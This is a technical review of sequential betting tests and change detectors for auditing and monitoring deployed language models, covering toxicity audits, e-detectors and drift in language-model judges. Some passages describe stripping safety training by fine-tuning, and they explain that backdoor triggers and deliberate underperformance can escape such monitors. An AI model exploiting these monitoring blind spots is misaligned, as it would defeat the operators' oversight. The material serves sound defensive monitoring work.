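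The best bet maximises the average logarithm, a rule called the Kelly criterion. Here it gives b = 2.02 and a growth of 0.0132 per output, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. An alarm then takes roughly 260 outputs on average. Ramdas and colleagues note that, for independent data and small α, the same rule minimises the expected time until the wealth reaches 1/α.

The Kelly bet depends on the new rate, which the auditor doesn't know. One solution is to estimate the rate from the outputs so far and bet as if the estimate were right. But if the first output is unsafe, the estimated rate is 100% and the matching bet is b = 100. The next safe output then reduces the wealth to zero, where it stays, because later bets can only multiply it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and report that slightly smoothing the estimate is often enough to avoid it.

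Alternatively, the auditor can use a mixture, dividing the starting money among several bets. Putting half on the best bet for a 2% rate and half on the best bet for 5% gives 37 after 5 unsafe outputs in 100, and 2.6 after 3. The bet designed for 3% gives 35 and 3.7 in the same two cases, so hedging loses little here. An average of e-values is an e-value if the auditor fixes the weights beforehand.

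The choice is harder when the auditor compares two whole distributions and must learn both where they differ and how much to stake. A common method picks the stake that would have earned the most on past bets. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, argue that those bets relied on cruder estimates of the difference, so they are a poor guide to how much a bet based on the current estimate will earn. Their method leaves out each past observation in turn, relearns the difference from the rest, and checks how well it would have predicted the one left out. Estimates from few data were noisy and led to overly aggressive early bets, so the method also reduces the stake while uncertainty is high. With both changes, their tests had more power than earlier betting strategies on a range of real and synthetic problems.

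### Betting on the toxicity scores of two models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to test whether a model's behavior has changed. The auditor sends each prompt to the old model and the new one, and a scorer rates both answers. In their toxicity experiments, the scorer is Perspective API, a tool from Jigsaw that estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. High scores are therefore bad, unlike the safety scores in the earlier examples.

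A small neural network, φ, converts each toxicity score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half. The payoff for a pair of answers is

1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score).

If both models produce the same distribution of scores, the two φ terms have the same average and cancel, so the payoff averages 1. This holds for any network that the auditor trained before the pair came in. A poor network makes the test less powerful, but it can't push the false alarm rate above its bound. Because q is less than one half, the payoff lies strictly between 0 and 2, so the auditor can't go bankrupt.

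After each batch of pairs, the auditor checks whether the wealth has reached 20. If it hasn't, the auditor retrains the network on all the pairs so far to maximise the average logarithm of the payoff, and uses the new version for the next batch. This training scheme comes from *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (Pandeva, Forré and colleagues, 2023), in which one network learns both the stake and the function that tells the two distributions apart. Earlier tests chose the two separately.

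Suppose that 5% of the old model's answers and 15% of the new model's are toxic, independently of each other, and that the network has learned to output 0.2 for a harmless answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. If only the new answer is toxic, which happens in 14.25% of pairs, the payoff multiplies the wealth by 1.4. If only the old answer is toxic, which happens in 4.25%, it multiplies the wealth by 0.6. All other pairs leave the wealth unchanged. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.026 per pair on average, and the test raises an alarm after roughly 120 pairs. A real audit takes longer because the first batches are used to train the network.

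Pairing the answers also solves a problem with live traffic, where successive prompts depend on one another. If the two models are identical, the payoff averages 1 on every prompt, so the bound on false alarms holds for any choice and order of prompts, even if the auditor picks each prompt based on earlier results. The auditor needs continued access to the old model or to its stored answers.

### What the audit detected

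Richter and colleagues started from three models with safety training: Llama 3 (8B-Instruct), Gemma 1.1 (7B) and Mistral (7B-Instruct). They undid this training by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe responses, and saved 10 corrupted versions (checkpoints) of each along the way. They tested every checkpoint against the original model 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100 and an alarm level of 20.

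For Llama 3, the test detected the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. The further a checkpoint was from the original, the fewer prompts the test needed, and often a few hundred were enough. But even the closest checkpoints came from deliberate training on unsafe answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well the test would detect the small side effects of an ordinary update.

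To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, over 4,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but they repeated each comparison only 24 times, and even a test with a true rate of 11% would produce no false alarms in 24 runs about 6% of the time. They also compared each of the 10 Llama 3 checkpoints with itself, which is more informative. One checkpoint produced 2 alarms in 24 runs (8%) and the other nine produced none, for a total of 2 alarms in 240 runs. The test's false-alarm rate therefore seems to be well below its 5% limit.

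They also ran an ordinary two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of 25 prompts. Its false-alarm rates for the three models were 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. Each test had 72 runs in total, with 4 false alarms for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and 1 for the betting test. These counts are too small to prove much, so the case against repeating an ordinary test rests on the mathematics.

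### Allowing for harmless change

A test that will eventually detect any difference is often too strict. Valentin (2026) describes this problem for probabilistic forecasts in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*. With enough data, a test of an exact null hypothesis rejects every approximate model, even one whose error is too small to matter. Likewise, an auditor with enough samples would find that nearly every update has changed a model's toxicity scores in some way.

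The remedy is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. In the example with a single rate, the auditor could accept any rate up to 1.5% and use the payoff 1 + b(x − 0.015). If the true rate is 3%, the best bet then increases log wealth by an average of 0.0059 per output instead of 0.0132, so detection takes more than twice as long.

Richter and colleagues add a tolerance ε for whole distributions. They define the distance between two models as the largest average of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any permitted network could achieve, which is the largest average profit per pair. The null hypothesis is now that this distance is at most ε, and the test divides every payoff by e^ε. Under the null hypothesis, the average payoff is at most 1 + ε before the division. Since 1 + ε never exceeds e^ε, the average after the division is at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies as before.

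The division reduces the wealth after every bet, so the test can miss changes larger than the tolerance. In the example with 5% and 15% toxic answers, the distance is almost 0.1, but an auditor can earn that average profit only by staking nearly everything on each pair, which is ruinous in the long run. The fastest possible growth is 0.0285 per pair. With a tolerance of 0.05, the division takes away more than this growth adds, so the wealth shrinks on average even though the distance is nearly twice the tolerance.

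Richter and colleagues state that a profitable bet exists whenever the distance exceeds ε. This is true when ε is zero, because the auditor can make the bet as small as necessary, but the example shows that it can fail when ε is positive. The bound on false alarms still holds, but the test is not guaranteed to eventually detect every change above the tolerance. Raising the price of the bet, as in the example with a single rate, avoids the problem, since for any rate above 1.5% some small bet makes money.

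To choose a tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured a change they consider harmless. Running Llama 3 with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, moved its toxicity scores by an estimated distance of 0.0038. The scores of a version tuned to refuse less were 0.076 away from the original's. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation or writing code, and tested each resulting model 24 times with up to 4,000 prompts, at tolerances between those two values.

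All five models had become more toxic on average, although none of the training was meant to have that effect. One of them, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than the model tuned to refuse less. At low tolerances the test detected all five in every run, but it detected each model less often as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance from the original.

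For one of the five models, the test raised 3 alarms in 24 runs at two tolerances where it should have raised almost none. That is a rate of 12.5%, above the 5% limit. If the true rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 24 runs would still occur about 12% of the time, so this could easily be chance. (Richter and colleagues give 8.6%, which is the probability of exactly three.)

The alarms may also have been correct, because the true distance may have been above the tolerance. The estimated distance comes from the profits of a network with limited training, and the best possible network would earn more. Richter and colleagues found that their estimates for two corrupted checkpoints kept rising until they had used every prompt. A tolerance of 0.0038 is therefore meaningful only for a particular network and amount of data, and another auditor couldn't simply copy the number.

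The choice of reference matters as much as the estimate. In a second experiment, the tolerated change in translation quality was the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For the 8B version of Llama 3, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a better translator, Aya-23-8B, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. For the 70B version, the worked examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance was 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference between that model without the examples and Aya-23-35B, which scored 0.123, in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts. Aya-23-35B scored over 50% higher than the Llama model, but adding worked examples had raised the Llama model's score by almost as much.

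A tolerance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The network can learn to bet on a fall in toxicity as easily as on a rise, so an update that makes a model less toxic may trigger an alarm. For safety, Valentin recommends one-sided tests, which reject only in the dangerous direction. A toxicity audit could do the same by allowing only networks whose output falls as the toxicity score rises.

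### What the audit can miss

Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger. Suppose one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. An audit of 2,000 prompts would then have an 18% chance of including at least one such prompt. Since the payoff is always less than 2, a single toxic answer can't double the wealth, and raising it from 1 to 20 takes at least five such answers, or about 50,000 prompts at that rate. A fixed threshold on the new model's toxicity score could raise an alarm at the first of these answers.

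The audit also depends on its scorer. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A scorer that consistently rates too high or too low also does little damage, because the network can learn to correct for it. The main difficulty is behaviour that nobody knows how to score from a prompt and an answer, and Richter and colleagues give deception, hallucination and deliberate underperformance as examples. An indirect measure can still help, but the test may then raise an alarm over an unrelated change.

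### Audits of newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Later audits have covered more systems, but they test for any change rather than a rise in toxicity. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses where customers access language models) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It used the probabilities a model assigns to a single token, which are cheap to request. The method compares adjacent windows of 24 samples and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the differences, so it resembles a windowed threshold more than a betting test.

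It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. The changes remain unconfirmed. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also tests whether the model behind an endpoint is still the same, and tries to use as few queries as possible. Its null hypothesis is that the model's parameters haven't changed. This test is useful for a regulator who has certified one exact version, but an alarm doesn't show whether the new version is more dangerous.

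*CELEUS* (2026) is mathematically closer to the betting test. It uses e-processes to evaluate a single fixed model, so the evaluator can stop labelling answers at any time and still have a valid estimate of the model's average loss. None of the three measures how many prompts a toxicity audit would need for a current model. If newer models produce toxic answers less often, the number is probably higher, because each prompt provides little evidence when failures are rare.

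### Stopping early or waiting for all the data

An alternative to a betting test is to choose the number of prompts in advance, collect all the answers and run one ordinary test at the end. With the same number of prompts, the ordinary test is usually more likely to detect a change.

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 normally distributed observations whose mean has shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary test at the 5% level detects the shift with 91% probability. A bettor who knows the size of the shift and raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 detects it within the 100 observations with 79% probability. For a bettor who has to learn the size from the data, the probability is 47%. An auditor whose network starts untrained is in a position more like the last bettor's.

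The chatbot example shows a similar gap. An ordinary test that rejects at 4 or more unsafe outputs in 100 has a false-alarm probability of 1.8% and detects an unsafe-output rate of 3% in 35% of cases. The bet with b = 2.02 detects that rate within 100 outputs in about 23% of cases.

In return, the bettor can stop early or continue. In the example with normal data, the bettor who knows the shift needs about 70 observations on average if there is no limit on observations, though some runs take well over 100. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) notes that tests of this kind typically have a power of 1 over unlimited time. In simulations in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), two such tests approached full power as data accumulated, while their false alarms stayed within the limit. An auditor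 with a fixed budget can't wait that long, so the power within the budget is the figure to compare.

Koning and van Meer argue that being able to look at any time need not reduce a test's power. An ordinary test at the 5% level is a bet that costs 1 at the start and pays 20 if the test rejects after the last observation, and nothing otherwise. At any earlier moment, the bet's value is 20 times the probability that the test will reject, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true for the remaining observations. An auditor can follow this value throughout and still reach the same verdict as the ordinary test after the last observation. In a typical run of their example, the probability of rejection passed 99.9% after 77 of the 100 observations. An older rule raises the alarm as soon as this probability passes a chosen level. If that level is 90%, the false-alarm probability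 is at most 5%/0.9, or about 5.6%.

The two bets differ in what they leave the auditor when the data run out. If the ordinary test doesn't reject after its last observation, the auditor has nothing left to stake and can't add another 100 prompts without starting a new test. A Kelly bettor who ends with a wealth of 11 can continue, and needs less than another doubling to reject. An auditor who changes plans before the last observation can keep the wealth the ordinary test has built up so far. For instance, if its probability of rejection has reached 30%, the auditor can run a new test at the 30% level on fresh data, and the overall false-alarm probability is still at most 5%.

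Richter and colleagues compared their test only with a repeated ordinary test, and only on false alarms. They didn't measure whether a single ordinary test on all 2,000 prompts would have detected more of the checkpoints closest to the original. A single test might well detect more in a one-off audit with cheap prompts and a fixed budget. The case for the betting test is stronger when each answer is expensive to judge, or when nobody can predict how large the change will be and therefore how many prompts to collect.

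## Watching a live stream when the change can come at any time

In the toxicity audit, the auditor knows when the model changed and starts betting then. A bettor who starts on the first day of a live service has the same problem as Wald's test without a lower limit, because losses build up for as long as nothing changes. For example, if each unsafe output multiplies the bettor's wealth by 3 and each safe one multiplies it by 0.98, then 10 unsafe outputs in the first 1,000 reduce the wealth from 1 to about 0.0001. If the unsafe rate then rises from 1% to 3%, the bettor needs about 700 outputs to get back to 1, and about 230 more to reach the alarm level of 20.

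### A new bet at every output

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet at every output, each with a fresh unit of money. Whatever the earlier bets have lost, one bet starts right after the change with its stake intact. The monitor can add up the wealth of all the bets, which gives the Shiryaev–Roberts form, or take the largest, which gives the CUSUM form. If every open bet receives the same payoff Lₙ for output n, each form needs only one stored number M, which starts at zero:

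Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Lₙ (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

In the first rule, the added 1 is the new bet. In the second, a new bet replaces the best old one whenever that bet is worth less than 1. Taking logarithms of the second rule gives the running sum from the chatbot example.

Both statistics are e-detectors. If nothing has changed, the average of M at the time of the alarm is at most the average number of observations up to then, whatever rule decides when to stop. This is because the monitor stakes one unit per observation, and fair bets can't return more on average than was staked. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, the average number of observations up to the alarm, or average run length, must therefore be at least 1/α. This bound holds exactly for short run lengths as well as long ones.

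CUSUM satisfies this bound by a wide margin, while the Shiryaev–Roberts form comes close to it. The table compares them for a rise from 1% to 3% at the first output, with a target run length of 29,100. The Shiryaev–Roberts figures are approximations that allow for overshoot.

| Rule | Alarm when M reaches | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold from exact calculation | about 200 | 29,200 | 354 |
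| CUSUM, guaranteed threshold | 29,100 | over 3 million | about 705 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, guaranteed threshold | 29,100 | about 42,000 | about 420 |

With the guaranteed threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts form takes only about a fifth longer to detect a change than CUSUM with an exact threshold, which requires a known baseline distribution. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when an exact threshold can't be calculated. It adds up the bets, while CUSUM uses only the largest one, and the sum is never smaller than its largest term. At the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts form therefore never raises the alarm later than CUSUM.

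The payoffs can come from any bet that is fair before the change, so the operator doesn't need to know the distribution of the scores. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on a basketball team's point differences over eight seasons. Their null hypothesis was only that the team lost by at least one point on average, and they assumed that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the team's best-known player had returned. For a chatbot, the null hypothesis could be that the average risk score is at most some limit.

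### False alarms over years of service

Suppose the chatbot produces 10,000 outputs a day and the operator sets the alarm level at M = 10 million. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1,000 days. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also gives a bound for shorter periods. The probability of a false alarm within the first m outputs is at most m divided by the alarm level, which is 3% for the first month and 36.5% for the first year. At 1,000 days the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

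An operator might prefer to bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Song points out that Ville's inequality gives this bound for a single e-process but not for a sum or maximum of many restarted ones. Shin and colleagues restore the bound by giving the restarted e-processes smaller starting values that add up to at most 1. Later e-processes start with very small values, so they need stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

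With the stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest, a bet that starts after a year of traffic must grow about 32 billion-fold to bring the monitor to 20. In the version that guarantees a run length of 10 million, a bet must grow 10 million-fold. The difference is about 8.1 nats. For a rise from 1% to 3%, this delays detection by about 600 outputs, or an hour and a half of traffic. For a rise from 0.01% to 0.03%, the delay is about 62,000 outputs, or six days.

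The extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time since the start, so it is acceptable when failures are fairly common. But the stricter guarantee covers only one run of the monitor. The operator has to restart the monitor after every update and every alarm, and twenty runs with a 5% limit each could produce one false alarm on average. A service that runs for years will have many updates, so the average run length is usually the more natural measure.

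### Any change, or only a harmful one

A conformal test martingale tests whether new data are still exchangeable with old data, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applies it to detecting changes. The monitor gives each output a strangeness score, such as its distance from typical past outputs. The new output's p-value is the share of outputs so far that are at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

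The bettor bets against this even spread. A payoff of 2 − 2p averages 1 when p is evenly spread, so the bet is fair. If the new output is the strangest of 100, p is about 0.01 and the bettor's wealth almost doubles. The operator doesn't need a model of the outputs, and can use the payoffs in an e-detector. But if each new output joins the reference data, the changed outputs gradually come to count as normal. Suppose 1,000 old outputs precede a change and every later output is stranger than all of them. After another 1,000 outputs, the p-values are spread between 0 and 0.5, and each output adds much less evidence than the first ones after the change did.

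Exchangeability can also fail for harmless reasons. If more users start writing in Spanish, the outputs change even if the chatbot answers as safely as before. *WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by reweighting past observations to allow for a mild shift in the inputs. The test then reacts mainly to changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, or to inputs too unlike the old ones for weighting to help.

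In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) test for harm directly, using a confidence sequence, a range that has a stated probability of containing the true value at every moment. To build one for the unsafe rate, the operator runs a separate bet against each possible rate and keeps the rates whose bettors have not yet reached 20. The alarm is triggered when the lower limit for the live risk exceeds the upper limit for the baseline risk by more than a tolerance. Even a large change in traffic therefore rarely triggers an alarm if the risk stays within the tolerance.

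This method needs a label for each output it counts. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) instead uses a second model's estimate of the error, but the shift may also make that second model less accurate.

A confidence sequence for the average since launch has the same weakness as a single bet. If the unsafe rate is 1% for the first 100,000 outputs and then rises to 3%, the average since launch doesn't pass 1.5% until more than 33,000 outputs later. Restarting the bets, as e-detectors do, avoids this.

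### Learning what to look for

All these monitors require the operator to choose a score in advance, although nobody knows how a model's outputs will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor choose the score while monitoring. Before each new observation, the bettor studies the stream so far and proposes a function f that should be higher after the change than before it. The payoff is

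1 + 0.5 × (f(new observation) − average of f over a calibration set).

The calibration set is a small sample from before the change. The payoffs go into a Shiryaev–Roberts detector.

If the calibration average equaled the true average before the change, the bet would be fair for any f chosen in advance, and the usual guarantee would hold. With a finite calibration set, the guarantee holds only approximately. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length meets its target in the limit as the calibration set grows. The bettor must not use the calibration set to choose f, because they could then exploit its peculiarities.

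To choose f, the bettor estimates the most probable change point in the stream so far and trains a classifier to tell the observations before it from those after it. The three bettors in the experiments give this classifier different features. The first uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. The second uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the embeddings down into a few active components. The third has a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, propose yes/no questions about the observations. An ensemble averages the detectors of the first and third bettors.

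Zhou and colleagues tested these bettors on three kinds of data. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. In streams of bird photographs, either the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The third data set came from a hospital's rheumatology department, where a model drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The vendor updated the model in February 2026, and the streams contained the doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after the update.

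The baselines were conformal test martingales, also in Shiryaev–Roberts form, with fixed scores. One score measured the distance from typical past data. Another measured similarity to a written description of the true change, and a third measured similarity to a description of an unrelated change. An "oracle" used the actual difference between the average embeddings before and after the change.

Zhou and colleagues checked for false alarms by running the monitors on 100 unchanged streams for the reviews and for each bird attribute. The run lengths were compatible with their targets or longer. They left out the language-model bettor because of its cost, arguing that it differs from the other bettors only in its choice of features and that this choice doesn't affect the guarantee. They didn't run this check on the clinical notes.

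The experiments measured delay as the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, and compared it across target run lengths. A missed change counted as the full remaining length of the stream. The adaptive monitors were generally faster than the fixed ones. On the reviews, the language-model bettor was only slightly slower than the oracle, and the ensemble came next. For both bird attributes, the ensemble was fastest, followed by the language-model bettor. On the clinical notes, the ensemble and the embedding bettor were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts rather than one or two features.

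On the reviews, the fixed monitor that was given a description of the true change was surprisingly slow. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing a description whose embedding points in the right direction. They didn't include a fixed monitor that asked a language model whether each review mentioned ambience, which would be the more relevant comparison for an operator who already knows what to look for.

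All the baselines accumulate evidence too, so the experiments measure the benefit of learning a score, not the benefit of a sequential test over a threshold. The constant stake of 0.5 could also be improved. For example, if f gives 1 to a review that mentions ambience and 0 to any other, log wealth grows by about 0.15 per review after the change with a stake of 0.5, but would grow by 0.30 with the best fixed stake.

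### How the monitor explains a shift

The yes/no questions also help explain an alarm. To find them, the language model first lists key phrases for each observation, and an algorithm groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model then turns these topics into questions and answers them for each past observation. The bettor keeps the few questions that best separate the data before and after the estimated change point. For the reviews, a typical result was "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?"

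There were 72 final questions about the clinical notes, across 18 streams. Of these, 46 were about unneeded content in the drafts, and the average share of notes with a yes answer to them fell from 79% to 60%. In one stream, the share of drafts with irrelevant non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. Rheumatologists had also reported that the new drafts were better structured and had less unnecessary text. The update therefore probably improved the notes, and the alarm correctly detected a change but was not a sign of harm.

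One less reassuring answer showed that the share of edits that corrected or improved diagnostic information had risen from 38% to 59%, which someone would need to investigate. The sorting into themes only weakly confirms what the doctors reported, because Zhou and colleagues based the categories partly on those reports. They also warn that a question may detect something correlated with the change rather than its cause.

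Language-model calls cost a median of $2.26 per stream of reviews and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes. These streams had only a few hundred observations, so an operator with 10,000 outputs a day would have to monitor a sample of them.

### A few labels and many cheap scores

Human reviewers can judge harm better than a verifier, but they can't read everything. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, combine a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions without giving up the guarantee. The bettor uses the verifier's guess to calculate a payoff for every output. A reviewer then labels some outputs, chosen at random with a known probability π, and for those the payoff becomes

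payoff from the guess + (payoff from the label − payoff from the guess) / π.

Dividing by π makes up for the outputs that no reviewer checks. The average payoff is the same as if reviewers had labelled every output, so a poor verifier slows detection but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

The probability π can't be too small, because a payoff must never be negative. If the payoff is 3 for an unsafe output and 0.98 for a safe one, and a reviewer corrects a safe output that the verifier flagged as unsafe, the corrected payoff is 3 − 2.02/π, which is negative if π is below 67%. Csillag and colleagues apply this minimum to every output, but by the formula only flagged outputs need it, because correcting an unflagged one can only raise the payoff.

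The operator could therefore have reviewers check 70% of flagged outputs and 5% of the rest. If the verifier flags 3% of outputs, reviewers read about 7% of all traffic. Finding an unsafe output that the verifier missed multiplies the wealth by about 41, because reviewers check only 1 in 20 such outputs and each one they find also has to count for the 19 they don't check. If the verifier is always right, evidence accumulates as fast as it would if reviewers labeled every output.

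Csillag and colleagues show that these payoffs can replace the usual ones in any procedure built on e-values, including e-detectors. They report that data-collection costs often fell 100- to 1,000-fold in their case studies, which included risk monitoring and change detection. Savings that large require many cheap predictions. With their uniform minimum, labelling one output in 1,000 requires payoffs that differ by no more than 0.1%, so each output adds very little evidence.

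### Dependent outputs and busy weekends

Xie argues that change-point monitoring should become a central tool for deployed language models. Tests before release aren't enough, because the retrieval system, the tools, the users and the refusal policy can all change afterwards. Xie offers no experiments to support the argument. Earlier answers also influence later prompts, which makes the statistics harder, so Xie suggests looking for changes in the distribution of the next score given everything that came before.

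E-detectors fit this description, but they require the average payoff to be at most 1 given the past. The chance that the next chatbot output is unsafe must therefore never exceed 1%, whatever has just happened. An overall rate of 1% is not enough. Paired unsafe outputs shortened the run length of the earlier CUSUM so much because the first output of a pair makes the second certain. The bet on the second is then no longer fair, and the threshold's guarantee no longer holds. Treating each conversation as one observation removes the dependence within conversations, but not between them.

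Tests of exchangeability are at least as sensitive to correlation between neighbouring values. Song simulated 1,000 sequences of 120 values with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and no change. A test at the 5% level that compared each sequence with random reorderings of itself found a change in 48.8% of them. Reordering intact blocks of 20 values reduced false alarms to 4.5%, but the test then detected a real change in only 22% of cases. With blocks of 5, it detected 70% of real changes and gave 10.4% false alarms. Song tested complete sequences rather than a live stream, but conformal test martingales also assume exchangeability.

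Traffic also varies by time of day and day of the week. Suppose the unsafe rate is 0.8% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, which averages 1% over the week. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 3% takes about 3,200 outputs on average to detect a rate of 1.5%, and a weekend has 20,000 outputs, so it would raise an alarm almost every weekend. The experiment on clinical notes can't show how serious this problem is in practice, because Zhou and colleagues drew the notes in each stream at random from the 60 days on either side of the update, which removes any weekly pattern.

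If the operator knows the weekly pattern, the simplest remedy is to bet against a separate baseline rate for each part of the week. A baseline that follows recent traffic needs less planning, but Song warns that it can hide a real change. Once the baseline window and the current window both fall after the change, the test has no difference to detect.

A more reliable comparison is a second stream from the same period, such as a random share of prompts that still goes to the old model. Shin and colleagues describe e-detectors that compare two such streams and remain valid when both drift together. Weekends affect both streams equally, but the operator needs access to the old model, as in the toxicity audit.

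### A baseline from few data

When the baseline is an estimate, the operator can bet against its upper confidence limit instead. After 100 unsafe outputs in 10,000, the 95% limit is about 1.2%. Detecting a rise to 3% then takes over a third longer, but betting against the limit protects against a baseline estimate that is too low. After 30 outputs with none unsafe, the limit is 9.5%, which is too high to be useful for monitoring a rate near 1%.

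Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found a calibration set of 30 to be enough in their experiments. They also ran simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration observations, and the average run length missed its target only with 10 observations and a target of 10,000. But the features that changed in their reviews and photographs were common, with baseline shares between 17% and 52%, while unsafe outputs are usually rare.

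Suppose the bettor's function f is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, and the true baseline rate is 1%. A calibration set of 30 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no unsafe ones. When it contains none, the calibration average is zero, so each unsafe output multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and safe outputs leave it unchanged. With a target run length of 10,000 outputs, the first false alarm then comes after roughly 900.

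If the calibration set does contain an unsafe output, the error goes the other way, and false alarms become extremely rare. The average time between false alarms, taken over all calibration sets, can therefore be above the target even though about three operators in four get far too many false alarms. Each operator has only one calibration set, so a good average doesn't help those operators. For rare harms, the calibration set should be large enough to contain many unsafe outputs.

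Saha and Ramdas's method needs no separate baseline sample. It runs a Shiryaev–Roberts detector against every possible constant baseline and raises an alarm only when all the detectors have reached the threshold. For a chatbot, an alarm means that no single rate of unsafe outputs fits the whole stream. The method detects both increases and decreases in the rate. A version for simple chains, in which each observation depends on the previous one, also detects changes in that dependence.

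These methods must use the stream itself to establish what is normal, so they cannot detect a model that is already unsafe on the first day and stays that way. A change soon after the start is also hard to find. Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm leaves some chance that the monitor never detects a real change, because a stream that behaved the new way from the start would count as unchanged. The exact calculations also slow down as the stream grows, since the monitor has to keep track of every starting point.

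The baseline also stops being valid when the model's behaviour changes. Xie notes that after an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new behaviour. Xie suggests human review, a fallback system or switching off a feature as possible responses. Until the operator has collected enough labelled outputs for a new baseline, a cutoff on individual outputs may be the only protection.

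## A falling score with two possible causes: the model or the judge

The monitors described so far depend on the verifier scoring answers consistently. This caused little trouble in the toxicity audit because one scorer rated the old and new models' answers side by side. A live service usually has only past scores for comparison, and its verifier is often a language model, called a judge, that another company runs. If the chatbot's average score falls, either its answers have got worse or the judge has started to score them differently. An operator who guesses wrong may roll back a model that has not got worse or dismiss a real decline.

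### How much judges change

The developers of Perspective API, the scorer in the toxicity audit, retrain it frequently, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When the researchers re-scored the models in HELM, a public benchmark, with a newer version of the API, the models' toxicity ranking changed.

Updating a language-model judge can shift its scores by large amounts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. The average grades of the two models differed by 19 to 133 points, depending on the pair, and the newer judge was stricter in three pairs and more lenient in two. An operator therefore can't correct for an update by assuming that newer judges are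 stricter.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that providers may alter the model or the software that runs it without changing the version label. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this drift as a separate problem from a provider swapping one model for another.

### Why a repeated 5% test gives more than 5% false alarms

The preprint *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two causes apart and compares it with a method it calls the industry default, though it cites no survey. In the default method, the operator keeps a set of items that people have scored, sends them to the judge now and then, and looks at the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Whenever a new score arrives, the operator runs a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps. The test divides the change in the average gap by its standard error and raises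 an alarm if the result is beyond ±1.96. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the stream has 240 such scores and the window covers 40. The stream then contains six windows that don't overlap, and the chance that at least one of them gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Including the many windows in between raises the chance to roughly 60%, according to a standard approximation for moving averages.

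Testing all the data so far, instead of a window, slows the rise in false-alarm probability because successive tests share most of their data, but it doesn't stop the rise. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and ran an ordinary 5% test after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The test rejected at least once in about 35% of 1,000 simulations, while an anytime-valid version did so in fewer than 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that with unlimited data, repeated testing can raise the false-alarm probability to 100%.

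### Anchors that the product cannot move

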